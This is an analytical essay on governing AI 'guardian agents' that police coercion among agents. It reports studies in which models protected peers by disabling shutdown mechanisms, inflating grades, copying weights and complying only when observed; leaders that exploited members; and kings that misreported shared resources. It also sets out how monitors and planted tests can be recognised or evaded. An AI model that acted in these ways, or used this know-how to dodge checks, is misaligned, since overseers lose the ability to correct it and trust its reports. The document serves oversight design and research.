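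All eight models in the study protected their peers in some runs. They inflated grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, followed the rules only when they appeared to be observed, or copied the other agent's weights to another server. The rates varied by model and scenario, reaching 99 per cent at most. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), a response to the study, singles out Gemini 3 Pro, which disabled the shutdown in up to 95 per cent of trials with a trusted peer. The models protected cooperative peers most strongly but also protected uncooperative ones.

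Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the study, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting the peer (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The study defines the effect by what the models did and makes no claim about consciousness or motives. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* places the effect in a sequence after self-protection and blackmail by models, but this sequence only organises earlier findings and adds no new evidence.

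*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the parts of the original study with statistically significant results, using five of the eight models and 50 runs per condition. In most scenarios, the models again protected better-liked peers more, but the replication did not confirm the size of the effect. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, so an update to the model may be responsible. Such an update could also make a guardian that runs on a company's hosted model more or less lenient without its owner changing anything.

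The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the AI peer and of the human did not differ significantly. In a second Fortune article (2026), the original researchers had suggested two possible explanations for the protection: a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The human comparison counts against solidarity but doesn't establish the cause.

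Evaluators can be biased even when no penalty is at stake. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents graded one another's answers. Their grades agreed well with the correct answers on two standard question sets, but shifted when a grader could see whose answer it was judging or when the answer was its own. This bias is a much milder problem than disabling a shutdown, and probably closer to what a guardian would face every day.

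None of these studies involved coercion or an agent that had harmed another. Their critics chose between following a company rule and protecting a peer, whereas G would have to choose between A and B, and letting A off would leave B unprotected. A reluctance to harm agents might then lead G to protect B. A fine or a week's suspension is also much less drastic than a shutdown, so G might be less likely to prevent it.

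The effect of past cooperation is more worrying when the guardian, G, is judging an agent accused of coercion. Agent A could be polite and reliable in all its dealings with G while threatening agent B, and G might then treat A more gently than a less cooperative agent that had done the same thing. G needs A's history to recognise a pattern of punishment, but the component that sets the penalty may not need to know A's name or how cooperative it has been.

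## When does a guardian agent become a source of control itself?

Making G harder to pressure also makes it harder to restrain. A guardian that ignores threats, demands new evidence for every appeal and never considers who has been helpful would resist pressure from A well. But it would be just as unmoved if B complained of unfair treatment by G. B's options then depend on whether it can turn to someone else, hire another guardian or leave the dock. Philosophers have argued over the same problem with human protectors.

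### One protector per territory

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, whose six conditions for coercion came up earlier, imagined a world without a state. People there have rights but no police, so companies sell them protection. At first, several companies operate in the same area. They come into conflict when two of them reach different verdicts on a dispute between their clients, and one tries to punish someone the other is defending.

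Nozick thinks only three outcomes are worth considering. If the same company always wins their fights, the loser's clients switch to it. If each company wins the fights close to its own base, clients move or switch until each company has its own territory. If the companies are evenly matched, they tire of the losses from fighting and let a third judge settle the cases on which they disagree. In every case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system.

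He expects this because protection against other people, unlike most products, is worth less when those people have a stronger protector. Customers therefore won't settle for a weaker company, and the weaker companies decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* also suggests that disputes between clients of the same company are presumably cheaper to resolve, so every new client makes the company more attractive to the next one.

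In the last stage of Nozick's story, the dominant company forbids outsiders to use unreliable methods of enforcement against its clients. It compensates those who lose by this, usually with free or cheap protection. Nozick argues that the company thereby becomes a minimal state without violating anybody's rights. It alone is strong enough to act on its judgement of other people's methods, though it claims no special right to judge them. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) quotes Nozick's statement that the company alone "enforces prohibitions on others' procedures of justice, as it sees fit".

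Something similar could happen at the dock if A's firm brought in its own guardian, H. Suppose G voids a transfer because A threatened B, and H restores it because H reads A's message as a warning. The guardians have no weapons, but the dock has only one booking record and one gate, so only one ruling can take effect. Firms would soon see little point in paying for the guardian that doesn't control the gate. Alternatively, G and H could agree on an arbiter. A different guardian might also control the dock across town, which resembles Nozick's territories.

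This reasoning applies to guardians that enforce rules. Two monitors could read the same messages and reach opposite conclusions without interfering with each other.

### Objections to Nozick

Nozick wrote partly in answer to libertarian anarchists, who want competing protectors and no state, and they have been among his sharpest critics. Murray Rothbard accepted that a dominant company could emerge somewhere but thought it unlikely, and he accused Nozick of deciding in advance what a free market would do. Warren considers stalemates and stable markets more likely than dominance. He also expects firms to bundle specialised services, as in private security and insurance today, instead of doing everything themselves.

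Roy Childs objected to treating a federation of protectors as a monopoly, because by that reasoning all the farmers in the world have a monopoly on food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that protection companies with a common court could still compete on price and on the kinds of protection they sell. The same seems true of guardians. If B could choose among three guardians that share an arbiter, it would have alternatives that it lacks with a single guardian.

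Other critics question whether the dominant company may suppress its rivals. Rothbard warned that if a protector may use force against merely risky activities, there is virtually no limit to what it may forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* adds that Nozick never considers how much compensation a reliable company should get if the dominant one closes it because its reliability is unproven. A new guardian would be in this position. G could refuse to recognise H on safety grounds because H has no record at the dock, and H could never build a record without recognition.

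Even a monopoly that arose fairly could behave badly later. Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2023) explains the anarchists' worry that people have no recourse if a monopoly protector neglects them, charges too much or violates their rights itself. Nozick took this seriously, but his minimal state has no competitors to keep it in check, and he mentions no constitutional limits on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a company might accept such limits to reassure potential customers. It would have less reason to do so once customers had nowhere else to go.

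### How the job itself confers power

A guardian agent could become powerful without defeating a rival, because much of what it needs to stop coercion also gives it influence over the agents it protects.

The power to decide what counts as coercion is the least visible. Suppose B's firm and four others tell G that they will stop using the dock unless it lowers its charges. Under the test suggested earlier, this is a refusal to trade, not coercion. But G applies the test, so it could class the message as a threat and suspend all five firms for complaining about the price, without any change to the written rule.

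G also has to read many messages to detect veiled threats and pressure from several agents at once. The same messages would show which customer B is about to lose and which firm couldn't survive a week's suspension. G could learn this without breaking any rule, and it would then know exactly which penalties to threaten.

A ban on coercion leaves G as the only party at the dock that may threaten suspensions, since somebody has to enforce the ban. Agents that rely on G's protection may stop maintaining their own defenses. For example, B's owner might remove B's instruction to refuse every demand because G now handles demands. If G later turned against B, B would be easier to coerce than it was before G arrived.

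A guardian can also hurt an agent by protecting it less than others. In the deterrence example, a successful threat earned A 4 points and the fine was 6. Suppose G catches 50 per cent of threats against the owner's favourite firm and 30 per cent of those against B. On average, A then loses 1 point for each threat against the favourite and gains 1 for each threat against B, so G has steered A's threats towards B without sending B a message. If both firms received equally many threats, a report on G's overall performance would give a catch rate of 40 per cent and would not show that B was less protected.

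Finally, leaving may be hard for B. Its firm would have to find bays elsewhere, and B would lose its record with G, which becomes more valuable the longer B behaves well at the dock. Under the reporting system described earlier, an agent with 20 confirmed reports and no rejected ones has a reliability score of 0.96. With a new guardian it would start again at 0.67, so its complaints would count for less at a time when it had no established relationships.

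Nozick considers whether other protectors could unite against an "outlaw" protector that attacks people, or whether people could boycott its clients. He doubts that a boycott would work, because much of what the outlaw does may stay secret and its clients may like the extra protection. He also observes that an open aggressor has a harder time than a state, since citizens often feel a duty to obey a state and cooperate voluntarily. A guardian that abuses a rule against coercion would have the same advantage as a state. Firms might accept a biased suspension from G because they see G as enforcing a rule they support, but they would resist the same treatment from A.

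### Power that G never uses

Most of these powers could leave no trace, because G might hold them for years without using them against anybody. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that unused power can still be a problem, and he distinguishes interference from domination. Someone interferes with a person by blocking or worsening that person's choices, and dominates a person by being able to interfere at will, whether or not they ever do. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he pleases. The slave still depends on the master's goodwill and may work hard to keep it.

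Suppose G has never wrongly suspended B, but could do so tomorrow and nobody would overrule it. B's owner knows this and tells B not to dispute G's fees, complain about late checks or book the bays that the dock's owner seems to want to keep for others. G has made no demand, so its conduct doesn't meet the conditions for coercion. An auditor who counted wrongful suspensions would find none.

Conversely, G can interfere without dominating. If it suspends A for a false report under a published rule, and A's firm can take the decision to somebody with the power to reverse it, then G isn't acting at will. Pettit's distinction thus directs attention to whether anyone can overrule G and how easily B could leave, as well as to how often G makes mistakes. (The dominated party here is B's firm. Whether an AI agent could be dominated in its own right is a separate and harder question.)

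A power can matter even if G is very unlikely to abuse it. Discounting that power would be reasonable if G's behavior were unlikely to change, but G's owner can rewrite its instructions overnight, and a model update can change its behavior too. Twenty months of good behavior are some evidence about the current version of G, but B also has to plan for later versions.

### How large a group exit can protect

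If B can leave, G has a reason to treat it well. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) works out when that reason is strong enough. It models agents that hand decisions to a "centre" which may exploit them. A group of firms that shares a guardian has a similar structure, although the model isn't framed in terms of guardians or coercion.

A group has m members, including the centre, and running it costs a fixed amount κ (kappa) per round, which the members share equally. The centre can exploit a member, which moves d points from that member to the centre in each round. Nobody can leave for L rounds, a period known as the lock-in. After that, there is a probability α (alpha) that the member has noticed the exploitation and leaves. After every round, the whole arrangement continues with probability δ (delta), so later rounds count for less. The centre does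 at least as well by behaving honestly if

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))

For example, suppose that seven members share the cost, with κ = 100, α = 0.5, δ = 0.9, d = 5 and L = 2. By exploiting one of them, the centre gains 5 points in the first round and an expected 4.5 in the second, or 9.5 in total. If the member then leaves, the remaining six share the cost, and the centre's share rises from 14.29 to 16.67 points, an extra 2.38 points in every later round. Allowing for the 50 per cent chance that the member leaves and the chance that the arrangement ends first, the expected loss is 9.64 points. This is slightly more than the centre would gain, so it leaves the member alone.

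With eight members, a departure would raise the centre's share by only 1.79 points per round. The expected loss falls to 7.23, which is less than 9.5, so exploitation becomes worthwhile. Each member saves more money in a larger group, but the centre has less reason to keep any particular member.

A longer lock-in has a strong effect because the centre collects more before anyone can leave, and the loss comes later.

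| Lock-in L, in rounds | Right-hand side of the condition | Largest group in which exit restrains the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 7 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 4 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.4 | None |

α is the probability that a member both notices the exploitation and acts on it. If α were 0.1 instead of 0.5, a lock-in of two rounds would allow only 3 members instead of 7. At α = 0, exit doesn't restrain a centre of any size. Selective protection at the dock could make α low, because B may never find out that G checks other firms' complaints sooner, or may notice but stay if no other dock is within reach.

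Groups can also be too small. Each member except the centre gives up some control, modelled as a loss of ℓ points per round. Joining is worthwhile only if the saving on the shared cost is at least that large, so m must be at least κ/(κ − ℓ). With ℓ = 60, a group needs at least 3 members. With a lock-in of two rounds, thirty firms would then have to form between 5 and 10 groups for each firm to be in one that is worth joining and small enough for exit to protect its members. With ℓ = 80 and a lock-in of five rounds, no such group exists, because joining is worthwhile only in groups of at least 5 and exit protects members only in groups of at most 4.

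Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also prove that a centre that gains nothing by exploiting one member gains nothing by exploiting several. They note that larger groups can exist and even be honest, since members might leave together or something other than exit might restrain the centre.

The limit on size depends on how the centre earns its money. In the model, a departure harms the centre only by raising its share of the cost. A commercial guardian that made a profit of 3 points per round on each customer would lose those 3 points when a customer left, whether it had ten customers or a thousand. If the other numbers stayed the same, that loss would restrain it at any size with a lock-in of two rounds. With a lock-in of five rounds, the profit per customer would have to be about 7 points. For such a guardian, contract length seems to matter more than the number of customers.

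### Thirty agents choosing their leaders

The condition also assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues relaxed this assumption in simulations with 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. They set κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and L = 5, which gives a range of 3 to 7 members. An agent on its own lost 1 point per round. An ordinary member of a group of seven lost about 0.74, or 1.14 if the centre exploited it.

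Each run lasted 20 periods of five rounds. At the end of each period, the exploited members had to leave their centre. The remaining members could stay or go, free agents could volunteer to lead a new group, and those without a group could join one. A member that had left couldn't return immediately, but regained the option at a random later time. Every agent was instructed to maximise its own payoff, and the prompts called exploitation "alternative treatment", so the results don't show that the agents would seek power spontaneously.

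The researchers ran five pairs of simulations. In each pair, one simulation began with a single agent at the centre of all 30 agents, and the other began with each agent alone.

| | Began under one centre | Began alone |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of 3 to 7 members | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of members' rounds with exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
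| Centres' share of the gains from cooperating | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100 per cent means the other members were collectively worse off than if they had stayed alone. This happened in four of the five runs that began under one centre. In all five runs that began with independent agents, the ordinary members gained a little.

No run settled into a stable arrangement. Cheaper shares attracted agents to the larger groups, some of which grew to 14 members. Their centres exploited members, those members left, new groups formed around the same or different centres, and the cycle repeated. Exit was certain and exploited agents always knew they had been exploited, yet exploitation remained common because a centre could expect other agents to replace those who left. Some centres gave this as a reason for exploiting.

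The researchers then showed a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the situations that the Luna agents had faced, though Sol did not run a society of its own. Both models almost always volunteered to lead, Luna in 96.5 per cent of cases and Sol in 99.2 per cent. This is unsurprising because a centre shares the cost and doesn't lose the 0.6 points for giving up control.

Sol and Luna differed more in how they used the position. Over 1,988 decisions, Sol began exploiting at least one more member 41.8 per cent of the time and Luna 31.8 per cent. As the theory predicts, both did so more often in larger groups. Between groups of three to seven and groups of more than seven, the rate rose from 31.5 to 44.0 per cent for Sol and from 20.8 to 28.0 per cent for Luna. But when Luna exploited members, it chose a larger share of those available, 82 per cent compared with Sol's 74.

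In the 440 situations where only Sol exploited, the models' written explanations also differed. Luna mostly wrote about higher costs if members left, while Sol mostly wrote that others would soon replace them. A model's explanation may not reveal what caused its choice, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Still, members did return in these simulations, so Sol may have understood the situation better. If so, a dock that relied on exit to restrain G could find that exit restrained a more capable model less.

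### Kings and peasants

Agents in those simulations could at least leave. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (May 2026) put four agents in a group they could not leave and gave one of them more power than the rest. The agents took money from a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining money doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 was left. In each round, an agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained.

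In the equal version, all four chose at the same time and could take up to $30 each. A "boss" had the same limit but chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. In the harshest version, the king also told the others how much the pool contained, and they couldn't check. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models.

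The table shows how much the share of runs lasting all 12 rounds fell compared with the equal version. The last column gives a loose comparison with a guardian.

| The leader's extra power | Fall in the share of runs that lasted | Similar power in a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the others' choices and moves last | 34.5% | Reads everyone's messages before acting |
| Can also take everything that is left | 72.7% | Has no limit on its penalties |
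| Can also misreport the pool | 87.3% | Supplies the only account of what happened |

Removing the limit on what the leader could take did the most damage, but information also mattered. In the six models whose announcements Borah analysed, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low. A low figure could persuade the others to take less, leaving more for the king.

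The labels don't seem to explain the results. Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters for two models, and their behaviour hardly changed.

The kings often hurt themselves. Kings running on GPT-4o-mini took an average of $72.60 in the first round, and the pool collapsed almost at once. All four agents together earned about $42. When the same model played with equal power, the four agents earned $1,032, or about $258 each, so these kings would have earned far more as equals. Human kings in the laboratory experiment on which Borah based the games took an average of only $18.16, even though they played a single round and had no later income to protect.

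This is a problem for anyone who relies on exit, because the delegation model assumes that a centre weighs current gains against later losses. A leader that destroys its own income in the first round either isn't making that comparison or is making it badly. The leader did have the basic skills. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini always identified a sustainable amount to take from the pool and nearly always computed correctly how the pool would regrow.

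Some models used their power with restraint. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept the pool going in every run as kings, and GPT-4o still did so in three of five runs when it could misreport. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run as a boss but in none as a king, so its good conduct with limited power was a poor predictor of its conduct with more power.

These leaders had no duty to the group and no rule to enforce. The agents couldn't exchange messages or punish one another, and each society ran on a single model. The experiment is therefore more relevant to understanding what unchecked power does to a shared resource than how a guardian with clear instructions would behave. Some of the models also date from 2024.

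### The case for one strong guardian

None of this shows that several guardians would be better than one. In the delegation model, a single guardian has the advantage of costing less. If 30 firms share one guardian that costs 100 points per round, each firm pays 3.33. If they form five groups of six, each with its own guardian, each firm pays 16.67, and the dock spends 500 points per round instead of 100.

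In the worked example, that difference is larger than the harm it prevents. If a firm under the single guardian lost another 5 points per round to exploitation, it would lose 8.33 in total, about half of what it would pay for an honest guardian in a small group. The values from the simulations reverse the comparison. A member of one large group would pay 0.03 and lose 0.4 to exploitation, while a member of an honest group of six would pay 0.17. The calculation also holds d fixed, but a guardian that knows nobody will leave could presumably take more.

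A single guardian can also apply one rule to everyone. With two guardians, A could look for the one that treats its messages as warnings, and B couldn't tell which behaviour was safe. A single guardian may also detect more, since seeing all the traffic gives it a better chance of noticing a threat divided among several agents. But its mistakes affect everyone. Separate guardians wouldn't necessarily correct those mistakes because, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out, formally independent centres may still behave alike if they run on language models.

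Rival enforcers could be dangerous because they could escalate disputes. Nozick expected protectors to refuse cover to clients who retaliated without permission, because each act of retaliation invites another and would draw the protector in. If H suspended B for reporting A, and G responded by suspending A, both firms would miss their deliveries over a dispute that began with one slot. In the war game described earlier, language models playing nuclear powers escalated more often than they backed down. A guardian that belongs to one side of a dispute has some of the same reasons as a head of state not to give way.

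Neither the delegation study nor Borah's compares one guardian with several, though the delegation simulations come closest. Members were exploited less in runs that began with independent agents than in runs that began with a single centre. But they were still exploited in 42 per cent of their rounds, and competing centres existed in both sets of runs. Having alternatives seems to have helped members a little, but far less than one would hope from a system in which every exploited agent left.

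The case for one enforcer looks fairly strong at a single dock, because the gate can carry out only one ruling at a time. The case is weaker when one company sells the same guardian to every dock in a region. That company could still save money by spreading its costs across the docks, but a firm in a dispute with it would have no other dock to use.

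## Who should govern the guardian agents, and how?

A firm with no other dock to use can't discipline G by leaving, so someone else has to. A second guardian could watch G, but it could be careless or biased too, so it would need a third to watch it, and so on. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the same problem when he asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives.

### Ending the chain

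The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up Juvenal's question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He separates the game a rule-maker intends from the "true game", which also includes the ways of breaking the rules. Enforcement succeeds when players do no better by breaking the rules than by obeying them. An equilibrium of the intended game doesn't enforce itself, because a player may still gain from a forbidden move. G's intended moves might be to hold messages, void transfers and suspend agents that make threats. In the true game, G's maker can also skip checks to save money, and G can suspend a firm for complaining.

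Hurwicz grants that an endless chain of guards would make enforcement impossible, but he observes that real societies enforce many rules fairly well. Some rules need no guard, such as a ban on leaving a car park by the wrong exit, which tyre-slashing spikes can enforce. Some people, whom he calls "intervenors", have both the integrity to resist corruption and the power to discourage it in others. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corrupt police, even though the police also have authority over the voters. Ambition can also lead officials to enforce rules. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials advanced their own careers by setting up a sting that ended in arrests.

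A chain of guards can also form a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. At the dock, G could watch the firms' agents, an outside auditor could watch G, and the firms could vote to dismiss the auditor. Hurwicz's circle works only if watching a guard makes it honest, which he assumes. Each guard in a circle also has some power over its own watcher, so G could go easy on firms that vote to keep a friendly auditor.

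Strulovici (2021) is much more pessimistic in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*. He assumes that guardians have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can strike a private deal, and finds that monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Suppose, for example, that the auditor would earn 10 points by reporting that G had skipped its checks, and G's maker would lose 50. The maker can give the auditor 30 points to keep quiet, which leaves both better off than if the auditor had reported.

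Strulovici and Hurwicz disagree mostly because Strulovici assumes there are no intervenors, while Hurwicz thinks they exist but are rare. The dock's owner can also make private deals harder, for example by keeping the auditor's identity secret until the audit is published.

### Planting threats

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) offers a way to keep a monitor working without a second monitor to repeat its checks. A 2010 version of the paper introduces the idea with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. Ann is too busy to check. If she pays Bob a bonus for each mismatch he reports, he can report one without counting, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same flaw. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

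Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On other nights, she pays him only if he reports none, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage.

Rahman points out that many organisations already do something similar. American airport security officials project images of bombs onto inspectors' screens and try to smuggle weapons past them. Companies that pay online workers to judge images include some images whose quality they already know.

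The dock's owner could plant fake threats among the agents' messages. Suppose G's maker spends 1 point on each message it checks and pays a penalty of 50 points for each planted threat that G misses. If a share π of all messages are planted threats, leaving a message unchecked costs the maker an average of 50π points. Checking is at least as cheap when

50π ≥ 1

so at least 2 per cent of messages must be planted threats, or 200 in every 10,000. The required share is the cost of a check divided by the penalty for a miss. A penalty of 500 points would reduce it to 0.2 per cent, but a small software company might be unable to pay that. Rahman's scheme has the same limit, since rarer tests require larger payments. If a check finds only 90 per cent of planted threats, the share rises from 2 to 2.2 per cent.

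G could avoid all misses by flagging every message. The owner therefore also needs to plant harmless messages that resemble threats, such as a warning about a fine or a joint complaint about G's charges. If these make up another 2 per cent of messages, and G's maker loses 50 points for each one that G wrongly flags, then the maker loses an average of 1 point per message if G flags everything, too. Ann can grade Bob every night because nobody else in the example takes money. But the dock's owner doesn't know which real messages are threats, so it can grade G only on planted ones.

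In the inspection game, the guardian has no reason to check once the agent it inspects behaves well. Planted threats give it a reason to check even if no agent ever makes a real threat.

They could also reveal favouritism, as in the earlier example where G catches 50 per cent of threats against the owner's favourite firm and 30 per cent of those against B. If G protected both firms equally, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in four with 20 planted threats against each, but only about one time in 200 with 100 against each.

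### If the guardian recognises the tests

Rahman's contract works only if the monitor can't distinguish planted cases from real ones. If G recognised every planted threat, it could flag only those, ignore everything else and still get a perfect score. Partial recognition also weakens the test, because fewer planted threats remain among the messages that look real. The table continues the example with a 50-point penalty.

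| Planted threats that G recognises | Share of messages the owner must plant as threats |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Half | 3.9% |
| 90 per cent | 16.9% |
| All | No share is enough |

Language models may well recognise such tests. In the peer-preservation study described earlier, some models followed the rules only when they appeared to be observed. A planted threat could stand out because its sender is newly registered, its wording is stiff or the threatened report never arrives.

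To make a staged threat realistic, the owner could copy the wording of past disputes and borrow established agents from the firms. However, a firm that lends its agent could warn G. Rahman acknowledges a similar weakness in his own scheme, which fails if the worker tells the monitor which instructions he received. The owner could avoid such warnings by staging threats between two dummy agents, although G might learn to recognise the dummies. An unsuspecting B would be the most realistic target, but the owner would then have to return any slot that B gave up.

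G's maker can't run the tests itself, because Rahman's contract fails if the monitor chooses the secret instructions. The owner could run them, but an owner who profits from G's favouritism has little reason to look for it. An outside auditor whom the firms can dismiss seems a better choice.

### Dividing the guardian's powers

Planted messages can show that G has stopped checking or that it treats complaints as threats, but they can't stop G from acting on such a judgement. To prevent that, the owner has to take some decisions away from G.

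Several recent designs divide or limit the power to govern AI agents. *AgentCity* (2026) describes an economy of AI agents with three separate branches. Agents write the rules for particular tasks, software carries them out, and people settle disputes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also limits the governing agents themselves, through software contracts that allow each one only the operations its role requires. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an AI overseer can reduce another agent's authority or require extra approval, but can never expand that authority. A responsible person can reverse the overseer's decisions.

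At the dock, the owner and the firms could write the rule against coercion, and G could look for breaches. A simple program could impose penalties, but only those on a published list. A person with no ties to G's maker could hear appeals. If five firms complained about G's charges, G could still call the complaint a threat, but it couldn't invent a new penalty, and the firms could appeal to someone other than G.

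These designs are proposals, and nobody seems to have tested such a division on a guardian against coercion. The table covers this and other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule-making, detection, sanction and appeal | G redefines coercion to suit itself | One company supplies all the parts | Proposals |
| Guardians built on different models | One model's bias decides every case | The models share the same mistakes | Indirect, from tests of overseers |
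| Logs that G can't alter | G hides what it did | Nobody reads them | Recommended, not tested here |
| Reasons for the sanctioned agent's principal | The firm can't contest a mistake | A learns how to avoid detection | Not tested here |
| Powers that expire | A temporary power becomes permanent | Renewal becomes automatic | Not tested here |
| Human review | G alone decides serious cases | The reviewer approves everything | Mixed |
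| Exit | G exploits the firms it protects | New firms replace those that leave | Simulations, with limited protection |

Buying two guardian products does not ensure that they differ, since both might run on the same model. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests putting the overseer on a different model from the agent it watches, to reduce favouritism and collusion between copies of one model. The tests of overseers described earlier support this indirectly, because a lie that fooled one model often did not fool another. The owner could require two guardians to agree before suspending an agent but let either one hold a message. This would make wrongful suspensions rarer without giving A more time to threaten B.

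Gartner also recommends "metagovernance" of guardian agents, which includes monitoring them in real time and keeping "immutable, timestamped logs" of what they do, according to IT Brew. One way to build such a log is to give each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry makes every later code wrong. The firms can keep copies of the codes without seeing one another's messages. G then can't rewrite its history, but it can still leave things out, so the dock's message gateway should write the log instead of G.

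A firm can't appeal effectively without knowing why G suspended its agent, so G should send A's firm the message, the rule it broke and the evidence that the threatened report was false. G could withhold details of its detection method that would help A reword its next threat, as long as the person who hears the appeal can see everything.

The reasons might also reveal that B complained. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a similar problem with a principal, an agent and a monitor whom the agent can threaten. If the principal acts only when the monitor reports something, the agent can infer from any action that the monitor has reported. Similarly, if the auditor investigates G only after complaints, G may be able to work out who complained and protect that firm less. The auditor should therefore start some investigations at random.

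It is useful for G's powers to expire because G can change. Its authority to suspend agents could lapse every six months and whenever its maker changes the underlying model. G would regain that authority only after it passes a new set of planted tests and the firms vote to renew it. The owner would still need a fallback until then, such as letting G hold messages but not suspend agents.

The owner also has to decide what happens when the people in charge do nothing. In *AgentCity*, software freezes suspect activity if the human branch fails to act. That default makes sense for a held message, but a mistaken suspension does far more harm, so a suspension should end after a day unless a person confirms it. The firms' software would also need a signal that a suspension was provisional. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report their condition to one another,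 includes a suitable label, "under-review", for an agent suspended until an operator examines its case. However, that operator can be software, so the label doesn't guarantee human review.

### What people can review

Nobody could review everything G does. In the earlier base-rate example, G raised 585 alarms for every 10,000 messages. At five minutes each, a person would need almost 49 hours to review them. The second check reduced the alarms to 106, which would still take about 9 hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that adding agents increases the volume and spreads the important behaviour across many exchanges, which makes it harder to follow.

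The reviewer should therefore concentrate on the decisions that are hardest to undo. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering as separate oversight practices. For held messages, auditing a sample each month would be enough. A person should decide on a suspension of any length before it causes an honest firm to miss its deliveries.

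A reviewer who sees only G's summary is mostly checking G's writing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that human supervision works only if people can inspect the process independently, whereas current agents control how their own activity is presented. The reviewer at the dock therefore needs the original messages and the gate log. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) allows for more layers of human reviewers above the first, which would help with careless reviewers but lengthen the chain of watchers that Juvenal worried about.

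G could also learn which cases to refer. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that chooses whether to act alone or ask for oversight, while a human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or step in. In one version, both players receive the same reward, which falls sharply after an unsafe action and slightly whenever the agent asks or the human steps in. They therefore do best by saving oversight for risky moments.

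The researchers trained two copies of a language model to play this game, using simulated office tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. By the end, the agent asked for help at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The overseer stepped in at 99.8 per cent of risky steps and 2.7 per cent of safe ones. The second copy played the human, so the result doesn't show how well a tired person would do.

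The game leaves out the most difficult case for a guardian, because the human can't override an agent that chooses to act alone. Overman and Bayati designed it this way to study when an agent would defer voluntarily. But a G that favoured one firm would have no reason to refer the cases that revealed its favouritism, so the dock's rules should decide which cases go to a person.

### A pool of supervisors

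In a second paper, the same researchers use several weaker supervisors to restrain a stronger agent they don't trust. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start with a safe default action. The agent proposes other actions and scores how useful each would be. Every supervisor also scores every action. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

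U − λΔ

where U is the agent's own score and Δ adds up how far each supervisor's score for the action differs from its score for the default. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the supervisors' concern gets.

Suppose G scores suspending A at 0.9 and the default, holding the message and asking a person, at 0.5. Three supervisors' scores for the suspension differ from their scores for the default by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to a Δ of 0.6. If λ is 0.5, the suspension's final score is 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6, which is higher than the default's 0.5, so G suspends A.

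After every decision, the system adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. Here ℓ is 1 if the decision turned out harmful and 0 if not, α is the rate of harm the owner will tolerate, and η (eta) sets how fast λ adjusts. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one wrongful suspension raises λ from 0.5 to 0.785. The same proposal would then get about 0.43, and G would have to hold the message instead. Each harmless decision lowers λ by 0.015, so after eight of them G could suspend again. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm falls to α or lower, even if someone deliberately chooses the hardest possible cases.

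The method was tested on 300 software repair tasks. For each task, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a thorough repair, a medium one and a minimal one. The thorough repair had a 50 per cent chance of carrying an instruction to insert a security flaw. Ten instances of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as supervisors. Each was given the repair and four random files from the project.

| Rule for choosing a repair | Flawed repairs used | Tasks solved |
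|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% |
| Supervisors, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Supervisors, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Supervisors, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

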